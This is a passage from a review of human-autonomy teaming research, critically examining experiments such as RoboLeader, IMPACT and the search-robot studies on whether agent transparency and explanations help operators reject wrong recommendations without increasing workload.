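The levels also help with different errors. If the airspace closure grew at 14:10 and nobody updated the planner, an operator with a level 1 display would have to compare the route with the notice on her other screen to catch the error. The time "13:30" in the level 2 line would reveal it to anyone who knows that the closure has changed since then. A line saying only that the route "avoids closed airspace" would also give a reason, but it would make the bad route look better.

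Chen's group put uncertainty at level 3 of the model because predictions depend on things nobody knows exactly, but the National Academies committee uses a 2012 scheme by Endsley and Jones that includes uncertainty at every level. The wind reading may be out of date, the program may have misclassified a shape in a photograph, the wind may change, and the chosen plan may fail even if all the forecasts are right. These call for different responses from the operator, who can ask for a new wind reading but can only allow for a change in the wind.

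Selkowitz and colleagues tried the SAT model on a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while keeping track of the robot on a small display. Each person used four versions of the display, in varying order. The simplest showed level 1 information, the second added the main motive behind the robot's current action (such as saving time), the third added predictions, and the fourth added uncertainty about what the robot had perceived. The researchers then asked SAGAT-style questions about the robot.

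Participants understood the robot's reasons better when the screen showed predictions than when it showed only levels 1 and 2. They also forecast its future state better than with either of the simpler displays. Their knowledge of its current state did not differ between displays, and adding uncertainty markings brought no further improvement. Trust was highest with the third version, and workload ratings were the same for all versions.

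Some of this was almost inevitable, because a person who has just read the robot's expected arrival time can say when it will arrive. The better score for understanding reasons is more interesting, since the third display gave no more reasons than the second. Perhaps people learned more about the robot's motives from a forecast of its fuel and time than from an icon labelling those motives. Researchers have separately tested whether such displays also lead to more accurate decisions, mainly with plans for drones and other vehicles.

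### Information in both directions

The original model covers only what the machine shows the person. The 2018 extension adds *bidirectional transparency*, in which the person also informs the machine. This is most clearly useful when each side has information the other lacks. In the paper's example, an agent displays the constraints behind its plan, and an operator who has seen an intelligence report tells it to ignore one of them. She could remove this pointless constraint only because the display showed her that the agent was following it and she had a way to reply.

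The robotic mule's display was a first version of this. It showed the robot's interpretation of what the soldiers around it were doing, so a soldier could notice when that interpretation was wrong. Soldiers could not yet correct these mistakes, and the designers planned to add controls for changing the priority of the robot's constraints.

In the drone team, the operator might enter that the sensor operator will be away from the screen for five minutes, that a walker has reported smoke on the north bank, and that she expects the helicopter crew to want a decision before 15:00. These entries correspond roughly to the SAT levels, except that she is informing the machine. They take time to type and help only if the planner can use them. In 2022 the National Academies committee said research still needed to establish the value of making the human transparent to the AI.

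### Live displays and backward-looking reasons

The same committee divides transparency, in its broad sense, into two parts. *Display transparency* gives a real-time understanding of what the AI system is doing. *Explainability* gives information afterwards about the logic or factors that led to an action or recommendation. The broad sense comes from Endsley and two co-authors, who in 2003 defined transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system".

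A live display shows the operator that drone 3 is about to turn back. An explanation that the planner always keeps a 10 per cent reserve improves her mental model of the planner and helps her anticipate what it will do tomorrow. The committee thinks decisions in fast-moving work will rely mainly on the live display, and explanations will mostly help later. When people have time to read and think, both can affect the current decision.

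The line between them is blurry in practice. The level 2 text in the table is a reason, yet it appears on the screen before the operator decides. The committee covers such cases in a footnote on anticipatory explanations, which come after the machine has formed its plan but can reach the person with the plan or even before it. For an experiment on complacency, the useful distinction is between information that arrives in time for someone to reject a bad recommendation and information that arrives only in the debriefing.

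### Volunteering information and asking for it

Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and Nancy Cooke studied what happens when a machine partner is poor at volunteering information. Their simulated reconnaissance aircraft has a crew of three. The navigator sends the pilot the flight plan. The pilot sets the altitude and airspeed, and negotiates them with the photographer, whose camera needs particular values. The photographer then tells the others whether the picture was good, so that the aircraft can move on. The crew communicate by text chat, and each member sees only part of the information.

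In the researchers' first experiment, believing that the pilot was a computer program was enough to change how people worked with it. Every pilot was human, but the researchers told some teams that theirs was a program. *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) recounts that people who believed this liked the pilot more, reported less workload and made more suggestions to it. They also planned less than the other teams and were less efficient at photographing targets.

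*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of team, with ten teams of each kind, over five 40-minute missions. In the first kind, the pilot was a program built on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. In the second, the pilot was a participant new to the task, and in the third, a trained member of the research staff.

| | Program as pilot | New participant as pilot | Trained researcher as pilot |
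|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mission score | lower | lower | highest |
| Efficiency at each target | lowest | middle | highest |
| Unexpected problems overcome | fewer | fewer | most |
| Messages | asked more than they volunteered | volunteered more than they asked | volunteered more than they asked |

The program requested the information it needed but did not anticipate what the others would need. Lematta reports that the human members seemed to respond by no longer volunteering information themselves. Erin Chiou and John Lee had found something similar in a simulated hospital scheduling task, where people shared fewer resources with a computer agent that shared fewer with them. If this pattern is general, a machine that shares information only when asked will also receive less from its human partners.

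Teams whose pilot was a program still did as well as teams of beginners on the mission score and on overcoming problems, the researchers' measure of team situation awareness. The trained researcher's success as pilot is hard to credit to communication alone, because the researcher was also an expert at the task. A team can also understand a problem and fail to overcome it, so the measure of situation awareness is close to a second measure of performance.

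*Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* also measured how regular each team's communication was, by recording who had sent a message in each minute and calculating how much of the record consisted of repeating patterns. The paper treats the relation between this regularity and performance as a curve, and the results fitted that idea. Teams with the program were rigid, teams of beginners were erratic, and the better teams with a trained pilot were in between. In three example teams, however, the figures were 52 per cent for the rigid team, 34 per cent for the erratic one and 47 per cent for the good one, so the rigid and good teams were not far apart. Some of the rigidity also came from stretches in which nobody sent a message, and silence is an odd thing to count as coordination.

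The third experiment was the one with injected failures that Lematta also analysed. It had 22 teams, and a researcher imitated the program that served as pilot. In some failures a display went blank, and in others the pilot acted wrongly, for instance by flying on before the photographer had taken the picture. Over the missions, the teams got better at overcoming display failures but worse at overcoming the pilot's failures.

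The eight best teams volunteered information 1.18 times a minute in normal operation, 1.59 times during display failures and 2.04 times during pilot failures. The seven worst teams rose from 0.94 to 1.42 during display failures but stayed at about that rate, 1.50, during pilot failures. The best teams also asked questions twice as often during pilot failures as in normal operation (1.63 times a minute against 0.81). Asking is reasonable when a partner has stopped making sense, even if frequent questions may be a sign of poor anticipation when everything works. Lematta's analysis is consistent with this, since the best teams sent more messages with content or recipients new to the team than the middle group did.

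These figures can't show that talking caused the success, because the researchers ranked the teams partly by how many failures they overcame. They also designed the failures so that the solution was to send somebody the right message.

### Four policies for a search robot

Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, tested whether a robot should offer its reasons or wait to be asked. They had reason to expect that offering would be better, because the human teammate would not have to work out what she needs, phrase a request and send it. She would only have to watch for the information and take it in.

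Sixty people, mostly students, each guided a robot through a partly collapsed building in the video game *Minecraft*. The robot was really a researcher following a script. Participants watched its video feed through a narrowed window, marked victims on a paper floor plan, and recorded where the building had changed. In each of two missions the robot left its planned route at four blocked passages and four new openings. The second mission also had a wall that fell during the search and victims who would die if the team did not reach them within ten minutes. Fifteen people worked under each policy:

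- **Always explain:** the robot gave its reason whenever it left the plan.
- **Explain if asked:** it gave reasons only in answer to a question.
- **Explain if asked, after training to ask:** the policy was the same, but participants had begun their training by putting a question to the robot.
- **Never explain:** it reported its location and progress but politely declined to give reasons.

Chiou and colleagues added the training because hardly anyone in the pilot tests had asked the robot for information. People who received it asked many more questions about where the robot was and what it had found, but no more "why" questions than people who could ask without training.

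The policies made no significant difference to the share of victims that people recorded correctly, their workload, or their trust in the robot. There was also no significant overall difference in shared situation awareness, which the researchers measured by how accurately people mapped the collapses and openings. In pairwise comparisons, maps were significantly more accurate under *always explain* than under *explain if asked after training* (p = 0.020), but not significantly more accurate than under *never explain*. With six pairs to compare and no overall effect, a single result with that p-value is weak evidence.

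Chiou and colleagues nevertheless recommend that robots volunteer their reasons and answer further questions, and they write that a moderate level of explanation worked best. The finding about moderate explanation comes from regressions relating each person's results to the messages sent, which account for 21 per cent of the variation in victims found and 15 per cent of the variation in map accuracy. The regressions count only answers to "why" questions as explanations, which excludes most of what the *always explain* robot offered. If the researchers entered the raw counts, the best number of these answers was about one per mission. For volunteered messages, the coefficients suggest that people found the fewest victims at a moderate number of messages, which conflicts with the claim that moderate explanation is best.

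The lack of a clear result may have more to do with the task than with explanations. Participants could often see the blocked passage on the video, so they didn't need to be told about it. People under *always explain* also had the least experience of *Minecraft* (3.3 on a scale up to 7, against 5.7 under *explain if asked*), which may have hidden a benefit of explaining. The robot never made a mistake, so participants had no bad recommendations to reject, and the experiment can't show whether any of the policies would have prevented complacency.

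The same group then varied live status information and explanations separately, with about sixty more people in another virtual building. Some participants had a map with the robot's moving position and indicator lights for problems such as a low battery or a gas leak. Others could ask the robot anything about the mission. A third group had both, and a baseline group had a fixed map and a robot that answered only questions about its location. Sometimes the robot stopped, and the participant had a minute to work out why.

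This time, information clearly helped. The baseline group had lower awareness scores than each of the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. It also reported less trust in the team, and a higher workload than the two groups with live status information. Trust in the robot itself did not differ significantly between the groups. So either kind of information was enough to improve awareness, and having both added little.

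The comparison rather heavily favoured giving people information, though. Participants earned awareness points partly by naming the reason for each stop. An indicator light showed the reason for most stops, and people who were allowed to ask the robot could get it that way, while the baseline group had to infer it from the video. The experiment shows that people use a machine's explanation of its problems when they can't easily find out for themselves, whereas participants in the earlier study usually could.

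### More orderly talk without more awareness

The trained group in Chiou's experiment asked more questions but did not end up with a better map. A study of combat vehicle crews shows how a researcher who measured only communication could miss such a gap.

Kim (2021), in *Team Situation Awareness in Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, compared two ways of briefing a crew. Each of the 22 crews had a coordinator with a map and two operators who drove robotic vehicles through a simulated battlefield. Half the crews received *procedural* instructions, which listed each person's tasks. The other half received *exploratory* instructions, which only outlined the mission and left the crew to divide the work. The instructions were for the people, and the machines gave no explanations. Kim expected the exploratory crews to have better awareness because they would have to talk more.

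Kim scored awareness with both SAGAT and CAST. For CAST, a rater compares the messages a crew sent during an event with the smallest set needed to handle it. The hit rate is the share of those necessary messages that the crew sent. On routine requests for artillery support, procedural crews had a hit rate of 93 per cent and exploratory crews 89 per cent. Kim had predicted that exploratory crews would score higher. The difference was significant, but the test counted each crew's two missions as if they came from separate crews, which makes a small difference look more certain than it is. On unexpected events, such as a vehicle losing its camera, the hit rates did not differ significantly, though procedural crews sent fewer unnecessary messages.

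SAGAT scores averaged 13.1 out of 20 for procedural crews and 11.9 for exploratory crews, but the difference was not significant. The accuracy of the coordinator's map did not differ either.

In Kim's study, crews with higher SAGAT scores overcame more of the mission's 13 problems (a correlation of 0.56), while CAST hit rates had no clear relation to the number overcome (−0.07) or to SAGAT scores (−0.22). These results count against Kim's argument that CAST is closer to what makes a team effective because it captures the team's process and not just the sum of what its members know. The evidence is not conclusive, because with only 22 crews the true correlation between SAGAT scores and problems overcome could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

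The procedural crews probably knew whom to call for artillery because their instructions told them who did what. They followed the expected pattern more closely without knowing more about the battlefield. The same could easily happen with machine explanations. If a robot announces its reasons, the record will show the right messages reaching the right people, whether or not anyone understands them.

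### When there is no time to explain

An explanation in the middle of a fast task takes time away from it. Suppose each of the four drones needs a new route every two minutes, so the operator has a decision to make every 30 seconds. A 40-word explanation takes about ten seconds to read. If she read one for every route, she would spend a third of the mission reading, before checking anything or looking at the search itself.

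According to the National Academies committee, Miller (2021) concludes that people in demanding military work will be too busy to evaluate an AI system's performance as it happens. The explanation therefore has to come beforehand, in training, planning or the briefing, or afterwards, in a debriefing or review. A short briefing can explain many decisions. For example, if an operator learns before take-off that the route planner keeps a 10 per cent reserve and registers airspace changes only when someone enters them, she can use that to understand every route that day. She also knows to check the route in the minutes after an airspace closure changes.

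The opposing view, which the committee credits to Endsley and a US Air Force report, is that systems that learn need *more* information on the live display, because people can no longer rely on what they learned in training. If an update changes how the planner trades battery against speed, the briefing is out of date and the operator doesn't know that her mental model is wrong.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the best time to share information depends largely on how quickly it goes out of date. The reserve rule may last for months, so it belongs in training. The boundary of the closed airspace may last an hour, so the display has to show it, preferably as a time or a colour that the operator can take in at a glance. An explanation of why drone 3 turned back twice on Tuesday can wait for the review. A rule that changes during the mission is harder to handle, because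 it needs a proper explanation when nobody has time to read one. The machine could at least flag the change and hold the affected routes until someone has time to look, but holding routes also takes time away from the search.

The committee left open which information works best before, during or after a mission, and whether a live display should show it continuously, in sequence or on demand. The search-and-rescue experiments help only with whether a machine should offer explanations or wait to be asked, since all their explanations came during the mission. The closest evidence for giving the information in training instead is Bahner and colleagues' study of practice with failures. But their participants learned from watching a diagnostic aid go wrong, and a briefing slide about such failures may be much easier to forget.

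## Do people accept fewer wrong recommendations when the machine gives its reasons?

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory, each with 60 people. Unlike Chiou and colleagues' search robot, the machine partner gave bad advice a third of the time, and the researchers counted how often participants accepted it. In the first experiment, people who saw the machine's reasons accepted about two-thirds less bad advice than people who did not, but most of this benefit disappeared when the researchers added one more detail. In the second, seeing the reasons made almost no difference.

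### Leading a convoy with RoboLeader

Each participant led a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town: their own crewed vehicle, a drone and a robotic ground vehicle. The convoy followed a planned route, and icons on a map marked possible hazards such as roadblocks, snipers and dense fog. When the convoy approached a hazard, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour. The participant could accept the detour or keep to the planned route.

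She had to read her commander's messages to tell good advice from bad, because some of them reported that a hazard had gone. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), a doctoral dissertation on the same experiments, lists these messages, including one reporting that a gunman was no longer a threat and the sector was clear. In such cases RoboLeader still recommended the detour, and the right response was to reject it.

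She had other work at the same time. A message arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were meant for other units. She watched the vehicles' camera feeds and clicked on any threats she saw. She also answered 18 on-screen questions per mission, presented as requests from command, that tested her situation awareness. However, once she acknowledged a recommendation, the simulation stopped until she had decided.

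Participants completed three missions of about half an hour each. Each mission contained six route recommendations, two of them wrong, so each person made 18 decisions and could accept up to six wrong recommendations. The participants' average age was 21. Before the missions, they had about 90 minutes of training and had to pass a test.

Wright and colleagues randomly assigned 20 people to each of three versions of RoboLeader. The first version only recommended a change of path. The second also named the hazard the change was meant to avoid, which is level 2 information in the SAT model. The third named the hazard and said how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report of it. The researchers predicted that the reason would help but that the extra detail would overload people and make them complacent again.

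| Experiment 1 | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| People who accepted none of the wrong ones (of 20) | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Good recommendations rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct route decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Average decision time (seconds) | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Self-rated workload (of 100) | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 |
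| Trust in RoboLeader (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

The main result was as predicted. The published averages and standard errors imply that people given no reason accepted between 0.9 and 3.3 more wrong recommendations than people given one (95 per cent confidence interval). Adding the age of the report raised the number again, by between 0.3 and 2.7.

Seeing the reason reduced people's acceptance of wrong recommendations from 54 to 19 per cent. They still accepted 91 per cent of the good ones, against 93 per cent in the group without a reason, so they had become better at telling good recommendations from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of all of them.

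The effect on the whole task was smaller. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have made 12 correct decisions out of 18. The group without reasons averaged 14.1 and the group with reasons 15.7, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The drop from 15.7 to 14.7 when RoboLeader added the age of the report was not significant either.

The reason helped, which is a little surprising because the hazard it named was already on the map. Participants in every group had all the information they needed to choose the route. The reason also looked the same whether the recommendation was good or bad, so nobody could spot an error from the text alone. It probably helped by making recommendations easier to check. A participant who saw only "change of path recommended" had to find the icon, work out which hazard had prompted RoboLeader's recommendation, and remember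 whether command had cleared it. A participant who was also told that the change was meant to avoid gunfire only had to remember that the gunman was no longer a threat.

### Why one more number may have hurt

The extra detail in RoboLeader's message was only an abbreviation for "time of report" and a number of hours. It is unlikely to have overloaded anyone, and the workload ratings don't suggest that it did. People who saw the age of the report rated their workload lowest on average, although the groups did not differ significantly. They also reported less time pressure and frustration than people who saw only the reason, but neither difference met the stricter threshold that the researchers set because they were testing six scales.

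In their discussion, Wright and colleagues put more weight on ambiguity. They had told participants what the number meant but not how to use it. Someone who doesn't know whether a two-hour-old report is still good may let RoboLeader decide.

The messages in Wright's dissertation suggest another possibility. Fifteen of the 18 messages gave the age of RoboLeader's information as one hour, and the other three gave it as two or three hours. Participants who kept seeing "1" may have concluded that the information was fresh and the advice therefore sound. The higher trust ratings in this group fit that explanation. But the number should have made people more careful. A mission lasted half an hour, so an hour-old report was older than anything command had sent during the mission, and if command had since announced that the road was clear, participants could rely on that announcement.

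Some participants may have worked this out. Twelve people in the experiment got all 18 route decisions right, and six of them were in the group that saw the age of the report. The other 14 people in that group accepted an average of 3.8 of the six wrong recommendations, about the same as the 3.6 among people who saw no reasons and accepted at least one. The group's average of 2.65 therefore combines people who made no mistakes with people whom seeing the reason didn't seem to help. With only 20 people in the group, this pattern could be partly chance.

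The experiment can't separate ambiguity from false reassurance. A follow-up could teach one group to compare the age of a report with the time of command's messages, and give another group no instruction. For the drone team, the result suggests that a time stamp on the airspace map may not be enough unless the operator has learned how to use it.

### Trust and awareness pointed the wrong way

People made the best decisions when RoboLeader gave a reason for its recommendation but not the age of the report, yet they trusted this version least. Their trust was significantly lower than when it gave both, but not significantly lower than when it gave no reason. Usability ratings, on a scale from 8 to 56, followed a similar pattern: 46.8 without a reason, 40.8 with the reason alone, and 45.8 with the reason and the age of the report.

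Wright and colleagues think that people who saw the reason took a more critical attitude and so caught more errors. Catching errors may also have lowered people's trust. A participant who catches five of RoboLeader's six errors has good grounds for trusting it less, while one who accepts all six may never find out that they were errors. Part of the drop in usability may come from the questionnaire, which scored RoboLeader as more usable when people agreed that they "relied heavily" on it. A designer who chose between these three versions by asking users which one they trusted would have picked one whose users accepted more than twice as many errors as users of the best version.

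The awareness scores were no better as a guide, since on their own they would have suggested that the third version, which showed the age of the report, was the best. On questions about perception, people who saw only the reason scored lowest (0.1, on a scale that included negative scores), people who saw no reason scored 1.4, and people who saw the age of the report scored 3.9. Comprehension scores did not differ significantly. Projection scores rose across the three versions, from 1.9 to 3.9 to 6.2.

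The perception questions covered details such as how many dump trucks the convoy had passed. These had nothing to do with choosing a route, so answering them accurately did not necessarily mean a participant was better informed about the road ahead. Wright and colleagues suggest that people in the third group neglected the route decisions and spent the time looking around. That would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency as a shift of attention.

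Reading the reasons did not seem to hurt participants' performance on other tasks. Each group spotted about 45 targets on the cameras, and people who saw only the reason raised fewer false alarms than people without one (16.4 against 20.8). Workload did not rise significantly, and Wright and colleagues note that they found the same in an earlier drone-assignment study from their laboratory. However, the simulation paused while people decided. An operator whose vehicles keep moving would have to take the reading time from other tasks.

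### When people could see both routes

In Experiment 1, participants knew about the hazard on their own route but nothing about the detour. Experiment 2 had 60 new participants, who saw one hazard marked on the planned route and two on the detour. RoboLeader also gave longer reasons, which listed all three hazards and rated each one high, medium or low for how much it had counted in the recommendation. The third version again added the age of each report.

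This time the three groups accepted an average of 1.00, 0.90 and 1.50 of the six wrong recommendations, and the differences were not significant. They made almost the same number of correct route decisions (13.2, 13.3 and 13.4 out of 18), and their trust ratings hardly differed.

At first sight, the extra information on the map seems to have done the work of an explanation. Without any reasons, people in Experiment 2 accepted less than a third as many wrong recommendations as people in Experiment 1. Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowledge of the surroundings can reduce complacency, but later in the same report they concede that the low number is "not particularly informative on its own". The percentages of good and bad advice that people accepted show why:

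| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: good advice accepted | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| Experiment 1: wrong advice accepted | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Experiment 2: good advice accepted | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| Experiment 2: wrong advice accepted | 17% | 15% | 25% |

People in Experiment 2 rejected far more recommendations, both good and bad. They turned down three to four of the 12 good ones, compared with about one in Experiment 1, and their total scores were little better than the 12 they would have got by accepting everything. The researchers' explanation is that the map gave people two reasons to reject the detour and only one to leave the planned route. They cite a 1993 finding by the psychologist Eldar Shafir that people deciding what to reject look for reasons against an option, so they may reject the one they know more about.

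People in Experiment 2 already accepted few wrong recommendations, so reasons had little room to reduce that number further. They had much more room to reduce the number of good recommendations people rejected. RoboLeader's text should have helped with this, because it always gave the hazard on the planned route a high weight and the two on the detour a medium or low one. Those weights are a reason to treat one serious hazard as more important than two lesser ones. But people who saw the text rejected about as many good recommendations (3.80) as people who didn't (3.75), which counts against explanations more than the lack of a difference in wrong acceptances does.

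People who saw the age of the reports again accepted more wrong recommendations than those who did not (1.50 against 0.90), but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also spotted fewer targets (40.3 against 47.7, p = 0.052), perhaps because each message now contained three hazards, three weights and three numbers. Overload is a more believable explanation here than in Experiment 1, although workload ratings again did not rise.

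The two experiments are not enough to conclude that reasons help people who know little and do nothing for people who know more, because they also differed in the map, the length of the messages, the weights and the participants. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that they were comparing no information about the detour with some, in a task that pushed people towards rejecting it. A fairer test would give equal amounts of information about both routes.

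### Did some people benefit more than others?

Before the missions, participants took tests of spatial ability and working memory, and filled in questionnaires about their control of attention and their attitudes to automation. In Experiment 1, people who were good at mentally rotating cubes made better route decisions when RoboLeader gave only a reason. In the other two groups this ability made little difference. In Experiment 2 it had no significant relation to route decisions, but several other measures did:

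- People with less working memory accepted more wrong recommendations, though working memory accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation.
- People with a better sense of direction made better route decisions.
- People who reported good control of their attention also made somewhat better decisions (p = 0.051).
- People with high "complacency potential" on the attitude questionnaire rejected fewer wrong recommendations.

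Wright and colleagues conclude that individual differences matter more when operators have more information to combine. This is plausible, since weighing three hazards and remembering messages from command takes more working memory than weighing one hazard. But they tested several traits against many outcomes in both experiments, and some of these tests would have been significant by chance. The traits that mattered also changed from one experiment to the next, which makes the support for their conclusion weaker.

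The result for complacency potential is especially hard to interpret. People with low potential rejected more of the wrong advice in the two groups that saw reasons, but there was no such difference in the group that saw none. This might mean that reasons help people who are willing to question a machine, but the effect of the trait did not differ significantly between versions of RoboLeader, and only five people in the group that saw just the reason were classed as having low potential.

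People with high complacency potential also rejected more of the good advice and rated RoboLeader as less usable and trustworthy, which is the opposite of what we would expect from complacent people. A simpler explanation is that they paid less attention to the task in general, as Prinzel's results with an earlier version of the questionnaire also suggested.

### Were these people complacent?

The researchers treated each wrong acceptance as a sign of complacency. Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here, because an operator can miss an error even if she checks as often as she should. In Experiment 1, it was also sensible for participants to accept when they had lost track of command's messages. The researchers had told them that the detour was at least as safe as the planned route, so a wrong acceptance meant only an unnecessary detour, whereas a wrong rejection could send the convoy into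 a bomb. The machine's reason may have worked mainly by leaving people in doubt less often.

That would still be a benefit, since the convoy would make fewer pointless detours, but it isn't the same as making people check more. To show that people checked more, the researchers would have needed to record what participants looked at before they decided, as Bahner and colleagues did with plant readings. The convoy experiments had an eye tracker that recorded where people were looking 120 times a second, but the researchers used it only to estimate workload, from pupil size and the number and length of fixations. They did not report whether people who saw a reason were more likely to look at command's messages or the map.

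Decision time served as a second measure of complacency, on the theory that a quick decision involves less thought. The results don't fit well with the number of wrong acceptances. In Experiment 1, people who saw only the reason accepted the fewest wrong recommendations, but they were also the quickest when they did accept one (6.1 seconds, against 8.0 without a reason).

In Experiment 2, people who saw only the reason took longer over wrong acceptances than over correct rejections (14.4 against 11.3 seconds, not significant), which the researchers took as a sign of honest misjudgement. People who also saw the ages took about 12.4 seconds over both, which the researchers took as a possible sign of complacency. But when they compared the two experiments later in the report, they gave the average for those same wrong acceptances as 15.7 seconds, with a very wide spread. If that figure is right,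 the times are no longer a sign of complacency.

RoboLeader was also wrong far more often than the automation that usually makes people complacent. A route planner that makes one mistake in 200 would show its operator 199 correct reasons for every bad one. The operator might well stop reading them, as participants in the 1993 flight experiments stopped watching their meters. Experiment 1 shows that a short reason can help young, briefly trained people catch frequent errors when the clock stops for each decision, but not whether people would still read the reason after a month of good advice.

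### Giving the machine a voice

RoboLeader gave its reasons in writing. In *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface*, a doctoral thesis at Coventry University, Bogg (2022) investigated the effects of having the machine speak. Bogg argues for speech because an operator can listen while looking at something else, and because a human-sounding voice may make the machine seem more like a teammate.

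The thesis reports three experiments in simulated traffic control. The first compared spoken with written messages under four divisions of work, from manual control to a system that the operator only supervised. In the second, the operator spoke to the agent. Bogg named it after *shisa kanko*, the Japanese railway workers' practice of pointing at signals and calling out what they see. The third switched to traffic control for unmanned aircraft and added the agent's reasoning to its spoken messages.

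A voice alone made people more willing to adopt the agent's recommendations. This helps when the recommendations are good, but a voice doesn't help people tell whether they are. Bogg found that when the agent also gave its reasoning, people no longer trusted it too much or behaved unsafely as a result. This agrees with the first convoy experiment, in which giving the reason made people accept less bad advice and barely changed how much good advice they accepted. It also suggests that adding a friendly voice to an existing system without adding reasons could make complacency worse.

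The support is limited, partly because Bogg recruited colleagues and students at Coventry as participants. People who know the researcher may cooperate more readily with a talking agent, and they may not behave like controllers responsible for real aircraft.

In all three experiments in Bogg's thesis, people scored unusually low on SAGAT, the freeze-and-recall test, even though they performed well and made good decisions. Bogg concludes that the test and the theory of situation awareness behind it may not be valid, and recommends judging awareness by people's decisions instead.

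Low scores alone don't justify that conclusion. A test can be too hard and still rank people correctly. It should be judged by whether scores rise and fall with the conditions that ought to change awareness, and Endsley's review found that SAGAT scores usually do. The operators may also have had no need to memorise the details. A controller who can read an aircraft's height from the screen will do badly when someone hides the screen and asks for it. Bogg distinguishes explicit awareness from implicit awareness, which guides what people do even though they can't report it. A memory test would miss implicit awareness.

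A more serious problem with the proposed replacement is that if good decisions are the measure of awareness, nobody can test whether awareness leads to good decisions. An operator who accepts a good route without looking at it would also count as fully aware. In the first convoy experiment, people who were not given reasons accepted 93 per cent of the good recommendations, but this doesn't show that they knew what was happening on the road.

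## How much do explanations improve decisions in vehicle command tasks?

Most experiments on vehicle command, including Wright's convoy experiments, use a version of the same task. A program recommends a vehicle or a plan for a mission, sometimes wrongly, and the operator accepts the recommendation or chooses an alternative. The researchers vary how much of the program's reasoning the operator can see.

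### Better judgement or more caution?

Two rates describe her decisions. H is the share of right recommendations that she accepts, and F is the share of wrong ones that she accepts, so her rate of correct rejections is 1 − F. An explanation that only makes her more suspicious lowers both H and F, whereas one that improves her judgement widens the gap between them. Signal detection theory has a separate number for each effect:

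d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84. The first number, d′ ("d prime"), measures how well she tells right advice from wrong, and it is zero if she accepts both equally often. The second, c, measures her general readiness to accept advice, and it is negative if she leans towards accepting.

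Suppose a route-planning agent recommends 100 routes, 80 of them right. At first, the operator accepts 90 per cent of the right routes and half of the wrong ones. Once the agent explains its recommendations, she still accepts 90 per cent of the right routes but only 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Now suppose a second operator starts out like her but gets a stern warning about bad routes instead of explanations. He also comes to accept only 20 per cent of the wrong routes, but because he is no better at telling right routes from wrong ones, he has to reject many right routes as well.

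| | At first | With reasons | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (H) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Wrong advice accepted (F) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| d′ | 1.28 | 2.12 | 1.28 |
| c | −0.64 | −0.22 | 0.20 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 82 | 88 | 70 |

If a researcher counted only incorrect acceptances, the two operators would seem equally improved, even though the warned operator now makes 12 more mistakes than before.

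Both patterns appeared in Wright's convoy experiments. In the first, naming the hazard raised d′ from about 1.4 to 2.2, going by the group averages, which is close to the invented case. In the second, the fuller map made people who got no reasons more cautious, moving c from −0.8 to 0.2, but hardly more discerning, with d′ still only about 1.4 or 1.5.

### The IMPACT experiments

IMPACT was a US Department of Defense project on software that helps one person direct many unmanned vehicles. The operator chooses from "plays", which are templates for tasks such as scouting a route with a certain number of aircraft and ground vehicles. One aim was to build an agent that could recommend a play. The full system was for trained military personnel, but researchers used college students to test ways of displaying the agent's reasoning. The students defended a simulated base.

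Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, gave each participant eight missions with each of three displays. The agent offered a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. In three of the eight missions, the first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for the Australian defence department, adds that participants received four messages before each mission, two of which mattered. They then compared the plans for speed, coverage and the capabilities of the vehicles.

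The simplest display stated only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed what the agent was unsure of, by fading a wedge or vehicle icon and adding a line of text, for example that the effect of fog on speed was unknown.

Participants accepted about 76 per cent of the right recommendations when the display showed only the plan, 87 per cent when it added reasons, and 89 per cent when it also added uncertainty. The last increase was too small to be significant. Each person saw only five right recommendations per display, so two percentage points is one more correct acceptance among ten people. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that people were also best at rejecting wrong recommendations with the fullest display.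 Because H rose while F fell, d′ must have risen, so the displays improved people's judgement and didn't just make them more willing to accept.

Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed higher workload. They also rated the agent as more trustworthy and more usable. These are about the best results anyone has found with such displays. But the agent was wrong three times in eight, which gave participants a strong reason to keep reading the displays, and three wrong recommendations per display are very few for estimating how often one person catches errors.

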